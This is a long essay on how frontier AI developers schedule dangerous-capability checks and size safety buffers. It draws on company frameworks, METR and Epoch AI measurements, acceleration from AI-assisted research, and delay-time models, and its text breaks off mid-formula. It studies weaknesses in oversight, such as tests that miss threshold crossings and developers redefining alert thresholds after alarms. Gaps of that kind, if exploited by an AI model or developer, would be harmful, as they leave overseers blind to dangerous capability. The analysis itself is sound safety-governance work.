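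METR designed its 2024 experiment partly to estimate how much capability outsiders could add to a model, and tentatively concluded that it was hard to make a well-trained model dramatically more capable. But METR had access only to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which did not offer reinforcement learning, and it expected that substantial improvement was still possible. Later that year, OpenAI introduced o1, which was trained to reason using reinforcement learning. A safety buffer based on METR's 8-point gain would not have accounted for that kind of training.

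These gains have been hard to forecast. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, part of risk assessment work for the organization SaferAI, Eli and Joel tried to estimate how quickly the gains accumulate on a fixed model. They produced only very rough figures and concluded that existing data was insufficient. They called for experiments on how techniques combine, and for tests of dangerous skills instead of general averages.

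In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic required a comprehensive assessment to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Anthropic included headroom in case someone modified the model through the company's fine-tuning products, or stole it, in the months after testing. It gave no figure for this headroom and called the future effects "very difficult" to estimate.

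"Widely accessible" meant available to a moderately resourced group without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure, so the headroom did not cover the capability a thief could add with a secret training method. It also did not cover surprising advances, and the arrival of reasoning models suggests that these can add more capability than a model gains over a whole 4x interval between checks.

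OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, because agent software and elicitation keep improving. OpenAI says it applies safety margins and has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. But a lower bound does not show how much higher the true capability might be, and OpenAI does not state the size of its margins.

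## How fast capability grows per month, and what that does to calendar schedules

A calendar schedule, such as a check every three months, limits the jump only if the developer knows how much capability a month can add. If effective compute grows by a factor *S* each year, the jump over *m* months is:

**jump = S^(m/12)**

The time it takes to grow by a factor *k* is:

**months = 12 × ln(k) / ln(S)**

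Anthropic's example of a normal year combines a 3x rise in training compute with a 3x rise in algorithmic efficiency, for a 9x rise in effective compute. At that pace, effective compute rises 1.7x in three months and 3x in six, and it takes 7.6 months to rise 4x.

Anthropic defines double the rate of progress as two years' worth of progress in one year. This squares the yearly factor, so 9x growth becomes 81x, not 18x. At that pace, growth reaches 3x in three months and 4x in only 3.8 months. If safety checks are at most six months apart, the jump between them stays under 4x at the normal pace but can reach 9x at double the pace.

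### The measured pace

The 9x figure is only an illustration, but several measures of real progress can be converted into the same unit.

In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its time-horizon test and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with 107 days at the fast end of the range. The previous version had given 165 days (129 to 211), so changing the tasks shortened the estimate by a fifth. If a 4x rise in effective compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.4, as in the earlier conversion, a 131-day doubling time means that effective compute rises 4x every 5.4 months, or 21x a year.

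This test can no longer reliably measure the most capable models. Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, reports that the longest horizon reached about 17 hours in April 2026, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the result as continued exponential progress in some capabilities and weaker performance on tasks that require judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

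Epoch AI fits a straight line through the index scores of models that set a record when they came out. In its data from September 1, 2026, the record has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning training had gained 6 points a year.

Epoch AI's scores for Meta's Llama models give a rough way to convert points into compute. Meta trained every size of Llama 2 on the same amount of data, so the 70-billion-parameter model used ten times the compute of the 7-billion one. It scores 15.2 points higher, or 4.6 points per doubling of compute. In Llama 3.1, the largest model used about 50 times the compute of the smallest and scores 13.6 points higher, or 2.4 points per doubling. A gain of 14 points a year is therefore equivalent to an 8x to 56x increase in effective compute.

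Anthropic's 9x is near the bottom of that range, likely in part because the index also includes gains from post-training. Including those gains makes the higher figures more relevant to a schedule.

The fastest measured pace is at Anthropic, which keeps its own version of the index. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company and studied scores for released and unreleased models. Globaia reports that they found scores rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 since. That makes recent progress 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's own recent estimates were lower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites speedups of at least 1.5x from the Claude Opus 5.5 system card and about 1.7x from the Claude Haiku system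 card. METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer internal models.

| Measure | Date | Pace | Months for a 4x rise in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's illustration of a normal year | July 2026 | 9x a year | 7.6 |
| METR's time horizon | January 2026 | Doubles every 131 days | 5.4 (3.6 to 6.4) |
| Epoch AI's index | September 2026 | 14 points a year | 4.1 to 7.8 |
| Anthropic's version of the index | October 2026 | 29 points a year | 2.0 to 3.8 |

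The ranges cover only the uncertainty in converting each measure into compute, not the uncertainty in the trend itself. The conversions come from Llama models much weaker than today's frontier, and the last row assumes one point on Anthropic's index equals one point on Epoch AI's. Even so, three of the four rows suggest a six-month interval could allow more than a 4x rise.

### Single releases can outrun the trend

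Capability grows unevenly from month to month. The next table lists the largest gains at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from January 2025 to mid-August 2026. A gain is how far a new model's Epoch AI score exceeds the same developer's previous best.

| New model and previous best | Gain in points | Days between releases | Gain at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025), after Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 8.4 | 69 | 2.6 |
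| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), after Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.5 | 125 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), after Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 166 | 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), after Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.0 | 73 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025), after GPT-5 Pro | 4.8 | 65 | 2.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), after Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.8 | 12 | 0.5 |

The largest gain, 8.4 points in ten weeks, was more than three times the gain expected from the trend and is equivalent to a 3.6x to 11x rise in effective compute. METR's time horizon estimates show a similar step, from about five hours for Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. By the conversion above, that 2.4x rise covered a full 4x interval in 73 days, less than half the average time.

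Some of these gaps are probably overestimated, because the scores are uncertain by several points and picking the biggest differences from a long list favors those inflated by chance. Release dates can also mislead. Anthropic released Fable 5 12 days after Opus 4.8, so it must have developed the two models in parallel.

Epoch AI's prediction range gives another estimate of how far a model can depart from the average. The trend predicted a record of 168.8 for early December 2026, with a 90% range of 165.2 to 175.0 for the next record-setting model. The top of that range is 6.2 points above the trend, or more than five months of average progress. Globaia lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November, close to the top, although Epoch AI changed its statistical method that month and older scores also changed.

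### Is progress speeding up?

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3x or 3x. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

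Epoch AI's public scores offer some support. Between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year. From then until Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by about 22 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. The comparison is crude because each rate depends on only two models, but it does not rely on Anthropic's own testing.

The estimated speedup depends heavily on the method of analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and including models from all developers gave 1.4x. The all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, or because the rivals' earlier models were more closely tuned to the benchmarks. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted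 most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The public frontier showed no second acceleration through September 2026. Its record scores from late 2024 onward fit a straight line, and GPT-6 Astra's 166 in September was almost exactly on it. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone are consistent with a single step up at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but argues that the internal models rule this out.

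Progress also varies with the kind of work. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures when reasoning models arrived. It had not sped up on the fourth, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, though that test had only about a year of earlier data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark forecasts with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from index scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations had predicted.

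Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*: no scale of AI capability has equal units, so a point gained at 160 may represent more or less improvement than a point gained at 130. If Lewis is right, "twice as fast" partly reflects the choice of scale.

These objections weaken the case for an industry-wide acceleration more than the case for shorter intervals at Anthropic. A developer that is catching up still makes bigger jumps, and it has to time its checks to its own models' progress. Naam's objection matters more because the right pace depends on the danger. Models are improving fastest on tasks where success is easy to verify, as it usually is in a cyberattack. A developer should be more hesitant to apply the same pace to dangers that depend on scientific judgment.

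### When models help build their successors

All the intervals so far are based on a constant pace until the next check. But the pace can rise during an interval if each new model speeds up the research behind the next one.

There is good evidence that models speed up parts of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants tried to make a fine-tuning script run faster, with help from either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, which came out four months later. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours of human work to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup on one task.

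Neither number measures the rate of progress, because code is only one input to research and experiments still need chips and time. Anthropic also says in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress. METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is improving its models at twice the normal pace of 9x a year. It schedules safety checks 3.8 months apart to limit growth in effective compute between them to 4x. In that time its models become better at research, and the pace rises steadily from two to three times normal, averaging 2.5. Effective compute therefore grows 5.7x before the next check.

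Over a full year the difference could be much larger. Globaia summarizes forecasts by the AI Futures Project, which built METR's result into its model. Progress in 2027 would equal two years at the old rate if the speedup was a one-time jump, or four to five years if the gains compound. On Anthropic's 9x baseline, a 4x rise would take an average of 3.8 months in the first case and 1.5 to 1.9 months in the second. METR's data are not yet sufficient to tell which case is correct.

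### Tests for acceleration, and whether they come too late

Anthropic and OpenAI have both defined a level of acceleration that calls for a stronger response. Anthropic's threshold for automated research has two alternative conditions. It is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration", which requires both of the following:

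- Anthropic observes or expects overall capability to improve twice as fast as it would without significant help from AI. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations.
- The automation of research could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. That level requires stronger security. A model is "Critical" if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it brings about each generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024. At that pace, the step from o1 to o3, OpenAI's example of a generation, would take about four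 weeks. If a model reached "Critical", OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

Critics of OpenAI's test object that both conditions for the Critical level give late warning. If "several months" means six, the company would have made as much progress as in two and a half years at the old rate before meeting the second condition. At the baseline of 9x a year, that is a 243x rise in effective compute. The first condition gives little more warning, because the model would already be better at research than the best humans. OpenAI also does not define how to measure a generation's worth of improvement.

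Anthropic's test responds to a smaller acceleration, but a doubling is hard to distinguish from measurement error. In August 2026 the company published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the private indicators.

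METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR published the review 16 weeks after that date. At double the normal pace, effective compute grows 3.9x in 16 weeks, almost a full 4x interval. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) goes further and concludes that Anthropic has met its own test. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the review. In its filing to go public, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

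METR (2026) had raised a related problem months earlier in its review of Anthropic's February report, objecting that the company's argument failed to account for substantial acceleration before full automation. It also thought the staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence about the overall risk.

Relying on late signs is defensible. One strong release can look like acceleration, and several months of data help rule that out. A company also needs solid evidence before it halts development. Both tests also provide for earlier action. Anthropic can act on a doubling that it merely expects, and needs only a plausible link to automation. OpenAI's High level is meant to prompt investment in security and safety research before the Critical level arrives. Anthropic itself suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

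A developer needs much less proof to change a check interval than to halt development. An extra check takes staff time and a little compute, and the developer can return to the longer interval if the alarm was false. It should therefore shorten the interval as soon as its measurements suggest a faster pace, without waiting for either test to be met.

### A rule for shortening the interval

Because doubling the pace squares the yearly factor, it exactly halves the time needed for any given rise. This gives a simple rule:

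**interval = normal interval ÷ pace**

The normal interval is how many months effective compute takes to grow by the largest permitted factor at the normal rate. The pace is the current rate of progress divided by the normal rate. The table applies the rule to a 4x limit and Anthropic's illustrative baseline of 9x a year.

| Pace | Rise in 3 months | Rise in 6 months | Longest interval for a 4x limit |
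|---|---|---|---|
| 1x (normal) | 1.7x | 3x | 7.6 months |
| 1.3x (low figure METR considers plausible) | 2.0x | 4.2x | 5.8 months |
| 2x (METR's central estimate; Anthropic's test) | 3x | 9x | 3.8 months |
| 3x (high figure METR considers plausible) | 5.2x | 27x | 2.5 months |
| 5x (OpenAI's Critical level) | 16x | 243x | 1.5 months |

A developer should calculate the normal interval from its own models. If a normal year brings 21x growth, as METR's time horizons imply, the first interval in the table falls from 7.6 months to about 5.4, and the interval at double the pace falls to 2.7 months.

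The formula should use the highest pace that is plausible by the end of the coming interval, rather than today's best estimate. With METR's range for Anthropic, that means planning for 3x and checking every two and a half months. Forecasts are not a safe reason to choose a lower number, because three months before METR's finding, even the most bullish forecaster at the AI Futures Project gave a pace that fast less than a 4% chance.

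Measurements of capability growth should include internal models. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable answers. METR's observations date from September 23 but did not become public until November 9. An estimate based on public models would have missed that step for nearly seven weeks.

A single release can exceed even a cautious estimate of capability growth, so the calendar should only set the latest date for the next check. If measured effective compute reaches the 4x limit sooner, the developer should run the check then. After one slow month, the developer should keep the shorter interval until growth has stayed slow across several successive models.

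Six months, the longest gap Anthropic allows between Risk Reports, fits within a 4x limit only if the pace stays below about 1.26 times the 9x baseline. At five times the baseline, checks would be due every six and a half weeks, and a month-long comprehensive assessment would take up most of each interval.

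## Sizing the safety buffer

Checking more often reduces the capability gained between checks but does not eliminate it, so a developer still needs a safety buffer. Anthropic and Google both began with a buffer of 6x in effective compute, or about 2.6 doublings. With plausible inputs, the buffer needs to be several times larger.

### Buffers in company policies and EU rules

In 2024 Google planned a set of early-warning tests that it was confident a model would pass before it came within 6x effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a capability threshold. A model passes these tests by showing the dangerous skill. Google's check interval was also 6x or three months, so the buffer covered only one interval's growth. A model that gained both 6x in effective compute and three months' worth of fine-tuning between two checks could cross the threshold undetected.

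Anthropic left slightly more room in 2023, with a 6x buffer and a 4x interval. After a full interval of growth, the model would still be 1.5x (0.58 doublings) below the threshold. That margin had to cover both training during the check, as Anthropic intended, and any test error. In the hypothetical 100-day run described earlier, the check due on day 25 would have to finish by the middle of day 37, even if the previous test had been perfect. Anthropic later allowed about a month for a full assessment.

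Anthropic also relied on the buffer after release. If it found that a released model was more capable than its tests had shown, it would stop offering the model to new customers, but it expected the buffer would usually make a full withdrawal unnecessary. It suggested that more dangerous levels of capability might need a larger buffer because post-training and elicitation were improving quickly.

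Current policies don't give a number for the size of the safety buffer. In its 2026 framework, Google sets alert thresholds that should warn the company when a model may reach a capability threshold before the next full assessment. Google can base these alert thresholds on expert judgment as well as test results. It may move an alert threshold if progress speeds up, or after a model has reached it.

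The European Union requires a buffer without specifying its size. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers that sign up must include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

- changes in the source of the risk, such as capability gains after the assessment
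- weaknesses in the assessment, such as poor elicitation or a record of inaccurate results
- safeguards that may fail because someone bypasses or disables them

Developers must describe their margins to the EU's AI Office in the report they submit before putting a model on the market. They must also identify foreseeable conditions under which their case for the model's safety would no longer hold. Under this requirement, a developer could state the largest capability jump its buffer can absorb.

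### The buffer as a sum

The inequality from the first section, B ≥ J + E, becomes easier to use if the jump is split into its parts. Measured in doublings, the required buffer is:

**buffer = growth over the interval + post-training gain + test error + progress during the check and response**

Growth over the interval is the largest increase in effective compute that the schedule allows. The post-training gain covers improvements that effective compute does not include.

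The capability threshold may already account for some of that gain, as Anthropic's 2023 policy did for gains from cheap post-training. A developer with such a threshold should leave those gains out of the buffer to avoid counting them twice, provided its tests include that post-training.

The allowance for test error should depend on the danger being tested for. Google's 2026 framework notes that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than Google puts into assessing them, so its tests should be conservative. Google makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try significantly harder than it does. By that reasoning, tests for help with weapons need a larger allowance than tests for automated research.

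The last term covers what the model gains between the developer taking a snapshot for testing and acting on the result. It is zero if training pauses for that whole period, but it can be large if training continues. In the 100-day run, a 30-day check that starts on day 25 adds 1.1 doublings.

The EU's first two kinds of uncertainty correspond to terms in this sum, but the third does not. A developer can use a buffer measured in capability to decide when to have safeguards ready, but the buffer cannot compensate for safeguards that do not work.

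### A worked example

Suppose that training stops during each check, so the last term is zero. The other inputs are invented:

| Term | Average (doublings, invented) | Standard deviation (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth over a 4x interval | 2 | 0 |
| Post-training gain | 1 | 1 |
| Test error | 0 | 1 |

A standard deviation measures how far results typically fall from their average. If the post-training gain and the test error are independent and each follow a bell curve, the total averages 3 doublings with a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 doublings. The standard deviations of independent quantities combine as the square root of the sum of their squares.

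On a bell curve, 95% of results fall below the average plus 1.645 standard deviations. The buffer that holds 95% of the time is therefore:

**3 + 1.645 × 1.41 = 5.3 doublings, or about 40x**

A 6x buffer provides only 2.6 doublings, which is less than the average total. It fails about 62% of the time.

These percentages are for a model that tested just below the alert threshold at the last check, which is the case a developer has to plan for. A model that tested lower can gain more capability before the buffer fails. If the last clean result was equally likely to fall anywhere in the 3 doublings below the alert threshold, the 6x buffer would fail about 26% of the time and the 40x buffer about 1%.

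Halving the check interval to 2x removes one doubling from the buffer. If nothing else changes, the developer still needs 4.3 doublings, or 20x, because most of the buffer covers post-training and test error. In practice, a shorter interval would also leave less time for post-training gains to build up. The next table shows how much the required buffer depends on this and other assumptions.

| Change to the invented example | Doublings needed | Buffer |
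|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 40x |
| 2x interval | 4.3 | 20x |
| 2x interval, with half the average and half the variance in post-training gain | 3.5 | 11x |
| Test error with half the standard deviation | 4.8 | 29x |
| Large post-training gains always coincide with large test errors | 6.3 | 78x |
| Average and standard deviation of the total estimated from only six past intervals | 6.1 | 68x |

The case in the fifth row could happen. A newly discovered prompting method could make the next model more capable and also reveal that the last test understated the current model's capability. The two errors would then grow together instead of partly canceling out.

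The last row matters for any developer that bases its buffer on its own records. It can build those records by comparing each past test result with the best result it later got from the next model using better elicitation. The EU's reference to the accuracy of past assessments points toward this kind of evidence. But six comparisons leave the true average and standard deviation uncertain, and the buffer also has to allow for that uncertainty.

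### Whether a 5% failure rate is acceptable

A 5% risk adds up. If the risk is 5% in each of four intervals and the intervals are independent, the chance of at least one failure is:

**1 − 0.95⁴ = 19%**

A developer may face several intervals in a year that each begin with a model just below an alert threshold. One model would not normally account for four in a row, because it would soon trigger the alert, but the developer may track several dangers, each with its own threshold, and may train several models a year. To keep the overall risk at 5% across four such intervals, the developer would need a failure rate of 1.3% in each. In the invented example, that requires a buffer of 6.2 doublings, or about 70x.

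Risk limits in other industries provide a rough benchmark. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the highest risk that regulators and other bodies accept for accidents that kill at least 1,000 people. The limits range from one such accident in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years. The UK's safety regulator set the loosest limit in 1991 and later made it ten times stricter.

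A failed buffer leads to disaster only if someone steals or misuses the model, or the model causes harm on its own. If a developer has four intervals a year, each with a 5% chance that the buffer fails, the chance of at least one failure that year is about 19%. Meeting even the loosest limit would then require that no more than about one unseen crossing in 1,900 lead to 1,000 deaths.

Nobody knows the true proportion. If it were one in ten (an invented figure), the developer would need a failure rate of 0.025% per interval and a buffer of 7.9 doublings, or about 240x. This buffer size depends on the far end of the bell curve, where the developer has no data.

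### When no distribution can be trusted

The bell curve is especially doubtful for post-training. Epoch AI's central estimate of the gain from reasoning training is 10x, or 3.3 doublings. The invented curve would produce a gain that large only about once in 100 intervals. It would produce a gain of 100x, the top of Epoch AI's range, less than once in 100 million intervals.

If one interval in ten brings another such surprise, with a post-training gain averaging 10x instead of 2x, the 40x buffer fails 9.5% of the time instead of 5%.

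Alternatively, the developer can ignore probabilities and cover the worst plausible jump by adding up the highest credible value for each term. With 2 doublings of growth, a 10x post-training gain and a worst test error of 2 doublings (a figure invented for illustration), the buffer is 7.3 doublings, or 160x. With a 100x post-training gain, it is 10.6 doublings, or 1,600x. The result depends almost entirely on what the developer considers plausible, and few people would have chosen 100x before reasoning models existed.

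Another approach is to choose the buffer that tolerates the largest forecasting error. The developer starts with its best forecast of the total and asks how far wrong that forecast could be before the buffer fails. A larger buffer always tolerates more error, so the rule is useful only for comparing plans that the developer can afford. Here are two invented plans:

| Plan | Forecast total | Buffer | Error it tolerates |
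|---|---|---|---|
| 4x interval | 3 doublings | 5 doublings (32x) | 2 doublings |
| 2x interval | 2 doublings | 4.5 doublings (23x) | 2.5 doublings |

The second plan tolerates a bigger mistake with a smaller buffer, but requires twice as many checks. If the test was accurate, it would also withstand a 10x post-training gain, which exceeds the forecast gain by 2.3 doublings. The first plan would not, and neither plan would withstand a 100x gain. The rule doesn't require an estimate of how likely a surprise is, but without that estimate it can't establish that 2.5 doublings is enough.

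All three rules cause false alarms, which are alarms for models that would not have crossed the threshold before the next check. Under the 95% rule, a model that only just sets off the alarm has a 5% chance of crossing before the next check, so 19 out of 20 such alarms are false. Under the rule that covers the worst plausible jump, almost every alarm near the alert threshold is false. Under the rule based on forecasting error, the false-alarm rate depends on how large a buffer the developer is willing to accept.

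A second drawback is that the alarm can come early. The next table assumes that the model gains 3 doublings per interval, the invented average, and that each interval lasts 7.6 months, which is how long a 4x rise takes at Anthropic's illustrative pace of 9x a year.

| Rule | Buffer | Average time to cross the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| First published buffers | 6x | 6.5 months |
| Holds 95% of the time | 40x | 13 months |
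| Worst case, with a 10x post-training gain | 160x | 18 months |
| Worst case, with a 100x post-training gain | 1,600x | 27 months |

Two years of warning is disruptive if an alarm stops training, but less so if it only prompts the developer to prepare. A developer can set two alert thresholds. When a model crosses the outer one, which has a wide buffer, the developer starts work on safeguards and checks the model more often. When it crosses the inner one, the developer stops training if those safeguards are not ready. The inner buffer must be large enough to cover test error and the capability the model could gain before the next check.

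A developer can also use different rules for different terms. Growth in effective compute can be measured well, so a statistical estimate is reasonable for that term. For post-training, the record is short and already includes one large surprise, so planning for the worst plausible gain makes more sense. The EU's code likewise recognizes the precautionary principle where poor or missing data prevents a full assessment of a risk.

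### When the buffer exceeds the distance left

A developer may calculate that it needs 5.3 doublings when its latest model already tests only 4 doublings below the threshold. It can then shorten the next interval. In the invented example, post-training and test error together require 3.3 doublings, and only the remainder is available for growth:

**permitted growth = distance left − 3.3 doublings**

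| Distance left, according to the test | Largest permitted rise in effective compute before the next check |
|---|---|
| 5.3 doublings (40x) | 4x |
| 4.3 doublings (20x) | 2x |
| 4 doublings (16x) | 1.6x |
| 3.3 doublings (10x) or less | None |

With 4 doublings left, the developer could train up to 1.6x further before checking again. Once the model tests within 10x of the threshold, no interval between checks is short enough, because new post-training techniques and test error could account for the whole remaining gap even if pre-training stopped.

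The developer could instead cap further training until stronger safeguards are ready, which Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed for a model just below a threshold. Unlike a shorter interval between checks, a cap stays in place even if the model passes another check. It needs to cover post-training too. If the developer freezes both kinds of training, the buffer in the example still needs 1.6 doublings, or about 3x, for test error. It also needs an allowance for any capability that a thief, or a customer who can fine-tune the model, could add.

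A more precise test can also reduce the buffer a developer needs. In the example, halving the standard deviation of the test error reduces the buffer by half a doubling. In 2024 Google listed more precise early-warning tests among its possible responses if a model set off an alarm before safeguards were ready. A better test helps a developer whose buffer is slightly too small, but developing one takes time, and training should stay within the permitted growth until the new test is working.

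If none of these is enough, the developer can act as if the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic made this the default in its 2025 policy. If it could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would apply the stronger safeguards and run a follow-up assessment against the next threshold up. Anthropic expected there might be a long period in which it could not show that a model was close to a threshold but still could not rule out the risk.

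If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same protection, such as switching to a weaker model for requests in a dangerous field. If those were not possible, it would withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete the weights.

### Safeguards activated as a precaution

Anthropic used this rule in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against weapons-related misuse and theft of the weights. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed them, but Anthropic had decided to start preparing because it thought near-future models might. Opus 4 then performed clearly better on the key tests. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but could no longer rule that out.

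If Anthropic had waited for the Opus 4 results before it started preparing, it would have had to delay the release or find temporary measures.

The precaution was also limited and reversible. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes the new restrictions on use as narrowly focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic kept the option of removing or adjusting the protections if further testing showed the model had not crossed the threshold. It also ruled out the need for the next level of protection, as a developer must whenever it treats a threshold as crossed.

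Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. The *ChatGPT agent* system card acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, OpenAI's threshold for "High". The *GPT-5* system card gives the same explanation for applying the safeguards to gpt-5-thinking.

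OpenAI has since applied the stronger safeguards to more models. GPT-5.4 Thinking was its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). By July, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI was treating all three GPT-5.6 models, including the fastest and cheapest, as High in both cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI found that none of the three had reached High in AI self-improvement.

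These decisions are a sensible response to tests that cannot settle whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI notes in its governance framework that some of its tests can help show that a model is below a threshold, but that a model that passes them has not necessarily reached it. Treating every model that passes as having reached the threshold therefore produces false alarms, which OpenAI accepts to have safeguards in place.

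A precautionary decision about one threshold doesn't settle what to do about the next, which needs its own buffer and where a mistake may be more serious. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model that reaches the High threshold. For a model that reaches Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A warning just before release might therefore be early enough for High, but not for Critical.

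### Moving the alert threshold after an alarm

A buffer gives little protection if the developer can redefine it once a model reaches it. The first policies allowed some redefinition. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, an alarm paused training while the company investigated, unless the stronger security measures were already in place. The company could write new tests and continue if it decided that the original test had been too cautious, with a real buffer larger than 6x, and confirmed that the model was not close to the danger. Google's 2026 framework similarly allows the company to update an alert threshold if the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the capability threshold.

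Vague definitions make it harder to tell whether a developer has changed a threshold. Anthropic's 2023 policy defined one dangerous level as a 50% success rate on a list of tasks related to autonomous replication. It also explained that Anthropic's tests were designed to warn below the level of real concern. If a model had reached 50%, Anthropic could plausibly have treated the result as crossing either the capability threshold or only the lower alert threshold.

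*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, written the day Anthropic activated ASL-3, raises a similar concern about commitments linked to thresholds. It accuses the company of backing away from a 2023 promise just as its models reached the threshold. Anthropic had promised to define its tests for the next level, ASL-4, before training any ASL-3 model. By May 2025 its policy did define a higher threshold for weapons, but left the details of the ASL-4 safeguards for a future update.

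There are good reasons to allow some movement. A wide buffer is supposed to produce many false alarms, and a developer that could never correct an overcautious test would have to stop work on harmless models. An alarm also prompts closer investigation, which may provide better evidence than the original test.

Developers have a much stronger reason to question alarms than clean results, and this can make the buffer less reliable. Suppose that, in the invented example, a developer runs a second, equally accurate test after each alarm and continues if that test is clean. An alarm then stands only if both tests raise it. For a model that just avoids a lasting alarm, the chance that the 40x buffer fails rises from 5% to about 9%. If the developer instead ran both tests on every model and averaged the results, the chance would fall to about 3%.

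A developer can reduce this bias by deciding before the check what evidence would justify moving the alert threshold, and by looking for errors in clean results as carefully as in alarms. It can also publish any change before resuming training. Anthropic's 2023 policy required this, along with board approval and consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company.

The EU's code requires developers to log how and why their safety framework has changed, and to send updates to the AI Office within five business days of confirming them. The AI Office can then compare the margin a developer set before an alarm with the one it used afterwards. This is much easier if both margins are numbers, but neither the EU nor current company policies require that.

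## The chance of missing a crossing when tests are imperfect

A safety buffer gives warning only if a check detects that the model has entered it. If the test sometimes misses this, a model can pass one or more checks inside the buffer and then cross the capability threshold undetected. Engineers who inspect machinery have a similar problem, and their methods provide a way to estimate how often this would happen for a given buffer, check interval and test quality.

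### The delay-time model

In *Delay Time Modelling*, Wang traces the idea to a 1976 paper by A. H. Christer on building maintenance. Christer and Waller extended it to industrial plant in *Delay Time Models of Industrial Inspection Maintenance Problems* (1984).

The model divides the life of a machine part into two stages. In the first, the part works normally until it develops a defect that an inspector could notice. In the second, called the delay time, the part keeps working with the defect until it fails. An inspection prevents the failure only if it takes place during the delay time and the inspector notices the defect.

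An AI model entering the buffer corresponds to the defect developing, and the model crossing the capability threshold corresponds to the failure. The buffer corresponds to the delay time, but is measured in doublings of effective compute instead of days.

Suppose that inspectors notice every defect, and that defects are equally likely to begin at any point between two inspections. With an interval of *T*, the share of defects that end in failure is:

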